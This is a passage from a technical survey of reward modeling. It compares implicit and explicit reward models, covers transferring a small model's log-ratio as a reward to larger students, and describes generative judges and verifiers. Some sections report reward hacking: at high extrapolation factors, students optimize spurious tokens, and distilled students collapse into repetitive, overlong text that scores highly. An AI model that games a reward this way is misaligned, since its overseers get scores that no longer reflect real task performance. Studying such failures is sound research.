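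It is less certain whether implicit models are better in new domains. In the earlier study's reasoning tests on RewardBench, the implicit version of Gemma-2B scored higher than the explicit version after training on Arena (73.6% against 62.0%) but lower after training on UltraFeedback (71.7% against 83.0%).

### Is checking easier than generating?

A different explanation is that an implicit reward model is also a policy. Raising its score for a good answer makes it more likely to write that answer, so it may have to learn to produce good answers when it only needs to recognize them, which is often easier. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, makes this argument and adds that fitting the DPO objective well takes a larger model.

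The workshop paper also identifies DPO's use of token probabilities as a cause, which it considers inefficient for learning when the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. It proposes not converting the output scores into log-probabilities. In the one-word bread example, "Sure" and "Nope" would then no longer lose 0.1 each, but they would still be tied.

Swamy and colleagues developed the argument about checking and generating in more detail. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from relatively few examples. If the true reward is simpler than the policy that maximizes it, an explicit reward model can learn it from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

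A policy can be harder to learn than an equivalent reward because converting between them is easy in only one direction. A log-ratio is simple to compute from a policy, but turning a reward into a policy takes reinforcement learning. A model that fits log-ratios also has to learn the forecasts of later reward that its token scores contain.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and summaries of Reddit posts. They compared three rewards: an explicit reward, the DPO log-ratio, and the plain log-probability without a reference model. The explicit reward predicted held-out human choices best and the log-ratio worst. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

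They then used the explicit reward model to choose new training pairs for DPO. A policy generated 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a pair. Starting from the model before any preference training, DPO on these pairs gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than DPO on the human pairs, whatever fraction of the data they used. The new pairs also improved policies that had already been through DPO. Since the reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as those policies, it had evidently learned something from them that the policies had not.

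If this is because summaries are easier to judge than to write, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, a second round of DPO guided by the explicit reward improved the win rate by at most about one point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A reward model for ROUGE-L has to learn the reference summary, and a model that has learned it can just as easily write it. In this test, the second round brought no improvement. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging a summary is fairly simple.

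These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't rule out an explanation based on tokens. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so a readout that follows words has no disadvantage. Two-word summaries may have a similar effect because they leave little room for paraphrase.

### Ranking routes without finding them

Razin and colleagues showed that an implicit reward model can recognize correct answers without being able to generate them. They proved that an implicit reward can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. They did this by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by this factor and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. If correct answers had a total probability of one in a billion and δ equaled β, their probability would rise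 to only about 2.7 in a billion, so the model would almost never write a correct answer even though it ranked every pair correctly.

The theorem shows that such a model exists but not that training will find it. To test whether it does, the researchers used *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking up each connection, but no known method finds such routes efficiently in all large networks. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected one listed the points in an order that did not form one.

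After Pythia-1B was trained on 1,000 such pairs, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But it wrote no correct routes when given one attempt at each of the 1,200 training and test prompts. An implicit model can therefore learn to check routes as well as an explicit one does without learning to generate them.

This task suits a score summed over tokens, because a route is wrong as soon as two successive points are not connected. The policy in the theorem's proof also avoids most of the difficult forecasting that Swamy and colleagues describe. Early in a response, almost no continuation is correct, so with a small margin the log-ratios can stay near zero. The model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones only towards the end, when it can do so by checking the route. Good summaries are less rare than correct routes, so an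 implicit model that scores summaries may have to forecast their quality from the first few words.

The two groups also measured partly different things. Razin and colleagues explain differences in ranking accuracy, and they accept that the difficulty of generating may still help explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than those trained with reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues' claim concerns how many comparisons each readout needs, which the Hamiltonian experiment did not measure. Their evidence comes from one kind of task and one model family.

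The evidence that implicit models rely on tokens is broader, and this reliance predicts which shifts should hurt them. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes with Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the explicit model the average of the response's hidden states instead of the last one, and they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change altered the pattern. But the theory does not explain why implicit models sometimes do better in new domains, and the researchers expect that other factors also contribute.

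### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, but those gaps affect what a policy learns. In the earlier bread example, a reward model that scored "No", "Yes, briefly" and "Yes, sliced" as 0, 1.9 and 2 instead of 0, 1 and 2 would have perfect accuracy. But the best policy for those scores would give the three answers with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.50 and 0.37, so it would give the second-best answer most often.

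Reinforcement learning can also slow down when a policy's responses all get nearly the same score, because it then has little signal to learn from. After training on UltraFeedback, the average gap between two responses in a held-out pair, measured in standard deviations of the model's scores, was 1.01 for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues see the larger gap as another advantage of explicit models, though the measure counts a gap equally whether the model scores the better or the worse response higher.

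A test set also consists of responses collected beforehand, so it may not include the strange text that a policy can produce in training and that a reward scores too highly. Swamy and colleagues came closer to real training by picking the best of many samples, as did Lin and colleagues by running two rounds of iterative DPO. The explicit reward did better in both studies, but neither tested the rewards in a long reinforcement learning run.

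## Experiments that move a policy's implicit reward to another model

High ranking accuracy does not show that an implicit reward is worth optimizing again. To pass the reuse test, the reward has to train another model better than copying the original policy would. Several groups have tried this, most of them in 2026. They train a small model, use the log-ratio of its probabilities after and before training as a reward, and train a second model on that reward. The second model is usually larger, because the main aim is to save money. Reinforcement learning requires generating many long responses, which costs much less with a small model.

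### The policy that the transfer aims for

Call the small model the teacher and the other model the student. Training looks for the student policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the two versions of the teacher, $\pi_{\text{student}}$ is the student before this training, and α sets the strength of the KL penalty. This is the objective of the standard pipeline with the log-ratio as the reward, so the formula for the best KL-penalized policy applies and gives

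$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose the teacher's training reached the best policy for a reward $r$ with penalty β. The ratio is then proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{student}}\, e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$. Reinforcement learning on $r$ with a penalty of αβ would lead the student to the same policy.

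In the bread example, training changed the teacher's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Suppose a student is already better than this teacher, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and α is 1.

| Response | Teacher before | Teacher after | Ratio | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.039 |
| Yes, briefly | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.105 |
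| Yes, sliced | 0.20 | 0.53 | 2.65 | 0.60 | 0.856 |

Copying the trained teacher would lower the probability of the best response from 0.60 to 0.53, whereas using the log-ratio would raise it to about 0.86. The average true reward would fall from 1.40 to 1.35 with copying and rise to 1.82 with the log-ratio.

If the student starts out identical to the untrained teacher and α is 1, the target is the trained teacher, and the two methods are equivalent. Reusing the log-ratio can therefore beat perfect copying only if the student starts from a different model or α differs from 1, and researchers have tried both.

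### Earlier versions of the method

Two methods older than the recent experiments, emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, apply the idea during text generation, without training the large model. At each token, they add the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this produces the target given above, one token at a time.

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) derived the same target and trained the large model towards it. The loss is the squared difference between α times the student's log-ratio and the teacher's log-ratio, divided by the response length and averaged over a fixed set of responses. The loss leaves out the constant that makes probabilities add up to one. In the bread example, the student's probabilities multiplied by the ratios add up to 1.86, so no policy could bring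 this loss to zero on all three answers.

One experiment used a hand-written reward that gave a summary 0 if its length was between 20 and 30, and −1 otherwise. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward and transferred the resulting change to a model with 7 billion. The large model kept to the range about as well as a model of the same size trained directly on the reward, and its summaries had a different distribution of lengths from the small model's. In a test with ordinary preferences, the transfer raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%.

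### Direct on-policy distillation

The best-known recent version is Direct-OPD, which Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. The student writes its own responses, and at each position both versions of the teacher assign probabilities to the student's 16 most likely tokens. Each token's reward is the log-ratio of its two teacher probabilities.

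Each token gets credit for its own log-ratio but not for those of later tokens, and this changes the target slightly. In the bread example, applying the formula token by token gives the best response a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.86.

The main teacher was a pair of small reasoning models, R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the second being the first after reinforcement learning on math. That training had raised accuracy from 28.5% to 51.3% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 24.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025. Feng and colleagues trained three students for 300 steps on math problems and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

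| Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B were already better than the trained teacher, JustRL-1.5B. R1-Distill-7B started with 56.7% accuracy on AIME 2024. Ordinary on-policy distillation from JustRL-1.5B lowered its accuracy to about 50%, while training with the same teacher's log-ratio raised it to 63.1%. QuestA, a second teacher with different training data, also improved both students the researchers tried it on.

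The students apparently did not just imitate the teacher indirectly. The Qwen students reason in a different style from the teacher, and their most likely tokens overlapped fairly little with the trained teacher's throughout training. R1-Distill-7B, which resembles the teacher more, did move closer to it.

#### Comparison with direct reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues also compared transfer with training the large model directly. They ran reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B for up to 1,500 steps each. At five points in training, they transferred the small model's log-ratio to a fresh copy of the large one. Transfer gave higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than direct training for the same number of steps.

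Training the small model and transferring its log-ratio also took about half as long as training the large model directly. The full run took 160 hours for the small model and 320 for the large one, both on 32 GPUs, and each transfer added about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. The log-ratio taken after only 300 steps was less useful than later ones. In a similar test, a log-ratio from 100 steps of training on Qwen3-1.7B brought Qwen3-4B to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the level direct training had reached.

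These results show that training the small model produced a useful change with less compute, but not that transfer can reach better final performance than direct training. Comparing the two at the same number of steps gives little evidence of how well direct training would do if it continued until it stopped improving.

#### Response length and the KL penalty

The method worked best when training used only roughly the first 2,000 tokens of each response, although the tests allowed more than 30,000. With Qwen3-1.7B, training on 6,000 tokens moved the student further in the direction of the log-ratio but gave a lower average accuracy after 40 steps (45.6% compared with 48.8%). Feng and colleagues suspect that late in a long response the text no longer resembles anything the small teacher would write, so its log-ratios become large but unreliable.

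The KL penalty matters for the same reason. The student drifts towards text that is improbable under both versions of the teacher if the penalty is too weak, and barely changes if it is too strong. The best value differed between pairs of models, and a higher average reward sometimes came with lower accuracy. An ordinary reward model has this problem too, but here the scale of the reward is also unknown, because β can't be recovered from the two versions of the teacher. In the bread example, α = 2 would give the best answer a probability of 0.75 and α = 0.5 would give it 0.95, and a developer can't tell from the log-ratio which to choose.

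Their solution is to adjust α during training, raising it by 1% whenever the average reward is positive and lowering it by 1% whenever the average is negative, within limits of 0.5 and 2.5. This tends to keep the average reward near zero, so the log-ratio ranks tokens without pushing the student steadily in one direction.

### Does reuse beat copying in other hands?

Other groups have since repeated the comparison. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-4B teacher for 1,200 steps and transferred the result of that training to three larger Qwen3 models. The table gives average percent accuracy on seven math benchmarks and five coding tests. The trained teacher scored 56.1 in math and 55.4 in code.

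| Student | Math: start | Math: copying | Math: log-ratio | Code: start | Code: copying | Code: log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 56.4 |

The log-ratio did better in all six cases, but in math, copying alone produced 83 to 95% of the gain. The math students were larger than the teacher but started far below it, so they had much to learn from its answers. In code, where the students started closer to the teacher or already above its untrained version, copying produced less than half of the gain.

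Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, tested the gains on new problems. They chose the best version of each student by its scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, the competitions that Feng and colleagues had used to compare settings, and tested it on 93 problems from later competitions. With the JustRL teacher, four students gained 5.1, 1.5, 1.1 and 4.9 percentage points. With QuestA, they gained 5.2, 2.6, 0.0 and 2.0. The effect is real but smaller than the original figures suggest, especially for the strongest student, Qwen3-8B.

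The result also depends on the method of copying. In *D²-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) distilled larger Qwen3 models into smaller ones in three settings, with one training run for each method. Direct-OPD beat ordinary on-policy distillation in all three, with average scores of 34.1 against 27.6, 18.3 against 14.2, and 44.5 against 38.9. But two other methods scored higher than Direct-OPD in at least one setting. A method that approaches the teacher in small steps reached 37.7 in the first, and a form of copying that puts more weight on tokens the teacher favors and the student rarely uses reached 18.9 in the second. Some of Direct-OPD's advantage over copying may therefore come from flaws in the usual way of copying.

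### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

The other alternative to copying is to amplify the log-ratio. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply it by a factor λ and keep the weight on the KL penalty at 1, which is equivalent to setting α to 1/λ. If the student starts from the untrained teacher, λ = 1 gives ordinary on-policy distillation, and a higher λ moves the student past the teacher, which they call *reward extrapolation*.

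In the bread example, a student that starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 ends at 0.13, 0.26 and 0.61 with λ = 1.25. The teacher would have reached the same policy with β = 0.8 instead of 1. In this ideal case, extrapolation only reproduces, with less compute, the result of repeating the teacher's training with a weaker KL penalty.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math with reinforcement learning, which raised its average accuracy on four competitions from 15.4% to 46.0%. Distilling this teacher back into the original model gave 46.5%, and extrapolating with λ = 1.25 gave 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%. On code, the teacher scored 61.2%, the distilled student 60.8% and the extrapolated student 62.1%. A single student trained on both log-ratios also did better on average than the specialist teacher in each field.

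With λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the task well. Some tokens have very large log-ratios for reasons unrelated to quality, and a high λ makes the student optimize for them.

Later tests gave mixed results. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model in *REOPD*. Setting λ = 1.25 raised math accuracy from 46.3% to 47.5% but lowered code accuracy from 62.6% to 61.7%. Code accuracy was highest at λ = 1.5, reaching 63.6%. A method that extrapolates less on tokens where student and teacher disagree did about as well or better.

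Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, had less success. They tested four pairs of models from different families, with three runs for each method, and the extrapolated student with λ = 1.25 was worse than its teacher every time. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation on only one pair, Llama-3.2-3B, and even there it ended about where it had started. On Qwen3-4B, where reinforcement learning had improved the teacher only from 62.8% to 65.6%, the student fell to 48.8%. Noise may be part of the reason, because their version of the method scores only the token the student picked, and extrapolation adds variance that grows with $(\lambda-1)^2$, however little the teacher has learned. Ordinary distillation also lowered the score on this pair, to 59.2%, so extrapolation was not the only problem.

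The same method can therefore make a student outperform its teacher or severely degrade the student, depending on the models and the value of λ. This is weak support for the idea that anyone can take a log-ratio and optimize it further as a reward.

### Image models

The same calculation works for images. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) uses it to steer a large image generator without training that generator. Generators of this kind start from random noise and turn it into an image in many small steps. At each step, the network computes a *velocity*, the direction in which to change the current image. The method runs two versions of a small model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on the same unfinished image. It subtracts the first version's velocity from the second's and adds the difference to the large model's velocity.

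This follows from the target above. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and a velocity depends on the gradient of that logarithm, so multiplying the probabilities by a ratio adds a difference to the velocity. The difference can also be scaled up, as in reward extrapolation.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the large model improved on every measured reward and could surpass the small trained model. Rewards that depend on an image's broad layout transferred at moderate strength, while those that depend on fine detail needed greater strength. The models must share an internal representation of images, much as the language models in these experiments must share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. The transfer therefore works within a family of models but not between arbitrary generators.

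### Where the log-ratio is unreliable

#### Rare tokens

A ratio measures the relative change in a token's probability, but not whether the token was ever likely. A token that goes from 0.01% to 0.04% has the same log-ratio as one that goes from 10% to 40%, although both versions of the teacher will almost never write the first token. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that the reward can stay the same while the actual difference between the two versions shrinks to zero.

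This matters because the student generates the text. If it generates something that neither version of the teacher would have produced, the student's likely next tokens may all be rare for the teacher, and the teacher's log-ratios would then reflect accidental differences. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how much the teacher's probabilities had changed at each position, and trained only on the 10% of positions with the largest change. This beat ordinary Direct-OPD in seven of eight settings and matched it in the eighth, with an average gain of 0.95 points. Training only on the positions with the smallest change made the student worse than it was before training, and it eventually collapsed.

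#### Changes that training later reversed

Comparing only the first and last versions of the teacher also leaves out how it changed in between. Hou and colleagues saved a third version halfway through the teacher's training. They reduced the reward at positions where the changes in the first and second halves agreed only partly, and removed it where the changes went in opposite directions. This improved math accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points over Direct-OPD, and code accuracy by 1.2 to 2.7 points. The improvement suggests that the final log-ratio is a noisy estimate of the reward, since the intermediate changes would not matter if it were exactly the reward. It also suggests that a change is more trustworthy if training made it consistently.

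#### The wrong reference model

Computing the log-ratio requires the version of the teacher from before training, which developers don't always release. When distilling a larger teacher into a smaller student, Yang and colleagues tried using the student's starting version instead. The teacher's earlier version worked consistently better as the reference, because the student's probabilities also differ from the teacher's due to its smaller size.

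Fang and colleagues found something similar when the teacher's earlier version was missing. Extrapolation with the student as the reference scored 33.8, while ordinary copying scored 38.9. Their own method, which limits how far the target can move from the teacher at each token, was less sensitive to the choice of reference. When both references were available, it scored 44.3 with only the teacher's earlier version, 45.1 with only the student's starting version, and 47.2 with a combination. In that test, which used single runs, the teacher's earlier version had no advantage over the student's starting version, although theory recommends it.

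#### Collapse

The most serious failure is a student that stops producing usable text. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, using ordinary on-policy distillation, where the teacher's log-probability acts as the reward. They distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with no training beyond next-token prediction. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

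The loss had fallen smoothly throughout, so the optimization had worked and the fault was in the reward. Cui and colleagues ranked responses the student had produced before training by the teacher's score, and the top tenth contained far more overlong and repetitive responses than the rest. A repeated sentence is easy to predict, so a teacher can give each of its tokens a high probability even though it would never have started repeating itself. Excluding overlong responses from training raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%, and fine-tuning the student on good solutions beforehand prevented the collapse.

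Log-ratios can fail in the same way. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the average log-ratio at each position and keeps the reward only where it points the same way as ordinary distillation. The method outperformed other forms of distillation in math, science and code. But *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports that with a similar reward on tasks with many rounds of tool use, accuracy fell to 0% on both benchmarks after 20 updates. On one of them, all 800 attempts reached the length limit without a complete tool call. Training worked better when the log-ratio was used only to choose which positions to train on, with the teacher's ordinary scores as the reward.

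Both versions of the teacher stay frozen in these experiments, so the reward passes the independence test. But the student can still start producing text where the reward's errors are larger.

### A description of the task or a direction of change?

The results show that a log-ratio can improve a model that would gain less, or get worse, from copying the teacher. The log-ratio therefore passes the reuse test, at least for math and code within one family of models. It is less certain whether it does so by describing the task. It may instead record a change that happens to help many similar models, such as checking intermediate results more often or getting to the point sooner.

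The theory behind the method assumes that the teacher reached the best policy for its reward under a KL penalty. Feng and colleagues set the coefficient of that penalty to zero in their own reinforcement learning runs, so the log-ratio has no β and depends on when they stopped training. Hou and colleagues state that they don't assume an optimal teacher.

The reward in such runs usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. If the theory held exactly, all correct answers to a problem would have the same log-ratio, and all incorrect answers would share a different one. Any other differences in log-ratio, such as between short and long solutions that are both correct, must come from something other than the reward.

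Some evidence suggests that the log-ratio tracks correctness. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and the model it was trained from as the student, so the teacher's advantage over the student at the start was exactly the log-ratio that Feng and colleagues used. Responses with a higher average log-ratio per token were more often correct, but they were also shorter, so the log-ratio may partly have measured length.

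The same experiment suggests that successful distillation brings out abilities a student already has. Cui and colleagues found no problems that the student could solve only after training. They drew 256 responses per problem, and up to 1,024 from the untrained student on problems it had failed to solve, then checked the doubtful cases by hand. The untrained student solved 73 problems at least once and the trained student solved 65, although the trained student was right much more often on a single attempt. A general change of habits could have this effect without containing a description of the task.

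Such an explanation is more plausible because the models are related. The students in the main language-model experiments used the same tokenizer as their teachers, most of the tests were math competitions, and R1-Distill-1.5B is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model. Shao and colleagues had shown that even random rewards can greatly improve a Qwen model's math scores by strengthening behaviors it already has. A log-ratio taken from a run with random rewards might therefore improve another Qwen model too.

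This suggests a control in which a developer trains copies of the same small model with correct rewards, random rewards, and rewards for wrong answers, stopping each run at the same KL divergence from the starting model and a similar response length. Each copy's log-ratio to the starting model would then serve as the reward for training the same students, including some from other model families. If the random-reward version helped nearly as much as the correct one, little of the transfer would be due to the reward.

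Li and colleagues ran a related control on hidden states instead of log-ratios. Their method pushes the student's hidden states past the teacher's, in the direction in which reinforcement learning moved them. On R1-Distill-1.5B, it scored 56.4, compared with 54.5 for only matching the teacher's hidden states. Pushing equally far in a random direction scored 55.0, and using the difference from an unrelated model scored 54.8. The real direction's lead may partly be chance, because a single run with it in another of their experiments ended at 55.4. The control also tests only whether the direction matters, so it can't distinguish a reward from a useful habit, which would have a direction too.

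To test whether a log-ratio describes the task or only records how the small model changed, an experiment would need a reward that calls for opposite changes in the teacher and the student. The length experiment by Zhu and colleagues could be adapted for this. Suppose training shortens the small teacher's summaries to a target length between 20 and 30, while the large student's summaries start out too short. A log-ratio that describes the task would make the student's summaries longer, while one that records only the teacher's change would make them even shorter. However, the teacher would rarely have written summaries that were too short, so its training would have done little to teach it that those are wrong too.

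## How language-model judges and generative verifiers produce rewards

A generative reward model scores a response by writing a verdict on it, rather than by computing a log-ratio. It is a *language-model judge* if a developer only prompts it to grade or compare responses, often against written criteria, and a *generative verifier* if the developer has trained it to say whether an answer is correct. Both produce text, which the developer must convert into a number to use as a reward in reinforcement learning.

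### From a verdict to a number

The simplest method is to ask a question and read off one probability. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, follow a problem $x$ and a solution $y$ with the question $q$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and use the probability that the next token is "Yes":

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, q).$$

The probability of "Yes" gives more information than the word alone, since a model would answer "Yes" whether that probability was 55% or 95%.

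The model can also write out a check of the solution before it answers. Two checks of the same solution may find different things, so Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ of them, $v_1$ to $v_K$, and average the resulting probabilities:

$$r_{\text{avg}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k, q).$$

If four checks lead to verdicts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the reward is their average, 0.70. Zhang and colleagues normally used 32 checks. An explicit reward model always gives the same response the same score, so repeating the process would not change the reward.

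In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10, plus two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for taking both. The solution being scored counts the two services as $10 together instead of $10 each, so it gives a saving of $42 instead of $34. An explicit verifier scored it 0.999, but the generative verifier recalculated the price of the bundle and gave it 0.0015.

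A judge can also compare two responses. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, show the model both and ask which is better. If $p$ is the probability that it picks $y$ over a fixed comparison response $y_0$, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A 73% probability of preferring one response to another corresponds to a one-point difference in reward, and a 90% probability to a 2.2-point difference, so the standard pipeline can convert the judge's choices into rewards. But these choices may not fit a reward function. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

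*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the company DeepSeek that writes its own criteria. It generates principles for the prompt, then critiques the responses, then scores each one from 1 to 10. It does this several times and adds up each response's scores. On the bread prompt, three rounds might give "Yes, briefly" 6, 7 and 5 and "Yes, sliced" 8, 7 and 9, for totals of 18 and 24. A second reward model can estimate which critiques are sound, so that only the scores from those critiques are added.

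Some verifiers also receive a correct reference answer to compare with the response. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses such verifiers for reinforcement learning in many subjects, with the verifier's confidence as a graded reward. The reference answer then contains much of the task description, so the verifier mainly has to recognize a match.

### Training a judge

A direct verifier can learn by ordinary next-token prediction. Each training example contains a problem, a solution, a question asking whether the solution is correct, and the right answer, "Yes" or "No". Training raises the probability of that answer. A verifier that reasons also needs written checks to learn from. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write these checks and kept those that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak because a guess is right half the time, so they also showed Gemini, but not the verifier,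 a correct solution while it wrote.

They then mixed in examples of correct solutions, so that one model learned to solve problems as well as check them. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}},$$

where λ sets the share of solving. Each skill helped the other, although too many solutions made the verifier worse.

Mahan and colleagues trained a judge without reference solutions. They had Llama-3.1-8B write its own reasoning about pairs of responses and kept the reasoning that led to the recorded choice. Fine-tuning on this reasoning did not improve accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which was 67.4%, compared with 67.75% for the untrained judge. Using DPO to favor successful reasoning over failed reasoning raised accuracy to 73.9%, so the judge seems to have needed to learn from its own mistakes. A judge fine-tuned only on GPT-4's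 reasoning reached 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, while judges fine-tuned on their own reasoning reached about 77% on RewardBench.

When a judge is trained with reinforcement learning, the judge is itself the policy, and its reward depends on whether its verdicts match known ones. DeepSeek-GRM receives a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the response that the dataset labels best, and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average. The principles and critiques that the model writes affect its reward only through the final scores.

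Reinforcement learning can improve a judge much more than imitation does. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters to choose between stories. Its accuracy started at 60.0%. Fine-tuning on its own successful reasoning brought it to 60.7%, fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO to 83.2%. The starting model may matter too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the method failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and concludes that it needs a model that already reasons before responding. But Liu and colleagues succeeded with Gemma-2-27B, which is not a reasoning model.

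In all these methods the labels come from outside the judge, so a trained judge passes the information test if the policy has not learned from the same labels. A judge that is merely prompted can add only what its weights and the prompt already contain.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks

The 2024 experiments used models that are small and weak by today's standards. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and used them to pick the best of many solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. This raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% on new GSM8K problems, and from 28% to 44.6% on the much harder MATH-500.

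An explicit verifier could have provided most of these gains. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier on the math sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, again after training only on grade-school problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first with a single solution and then with the best of 32.

| MMLU section | Single solution | Explicit verifier | Generative verifier |
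|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The generative verifier's lead grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points as the problems moved further from its training data. This lead came from the written checks, since the two kinds of verifier did about equally well without them. This fits Razin and colleagues' comparison, in which generative models answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning and generalized much like explicit ones.

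Mahan and colleagues found a larger difference. They trained on UltraInteract, a collection of math, coding and logic problems. On held-out pairs, explicit reward models were right about 94% of the time and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning tests, the explicit Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing, which suggests that it had learned features of UltraInteract that favor the wrong answer elsewhere. A generative model without reasoning scored 70.8% on those tests, the untrained judge 76.6% and the trained reasoning judge 87.2%. Outside reasoning, the trained judge scored slightly lower than the untrained one, at 75.0% compared with 78.0%.

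Generative and explicit reward models perform more similarly when trained on broader data. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM and an explicit reward model from the same base, using as much of the same data as the formats allowed. Averaged over several benchmarks, the judge scored 69.9 with a single sample and the explicit model scored 68.6. The judge's score rose to 71.0 with 32 samples, and to 72.8 when the second reward model filtered the critiques. Without its principles, its single-sample score fell to 67.5. On questions with checkable answers, however, the explicit model scored 66.7 and the judge 59.8, the reverse of what Mahan and colleagues found for reasoning. A generative reward evidently does not always generalize better than an explicit one.

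### More accurate judges that train worse policies

All these numbers come from fixed sets of responses. Raychev and colleagues tested whether training with a more accurate judge also produces a better policy. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on Reddit votes for short stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reasoned before answering and some that only answered. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

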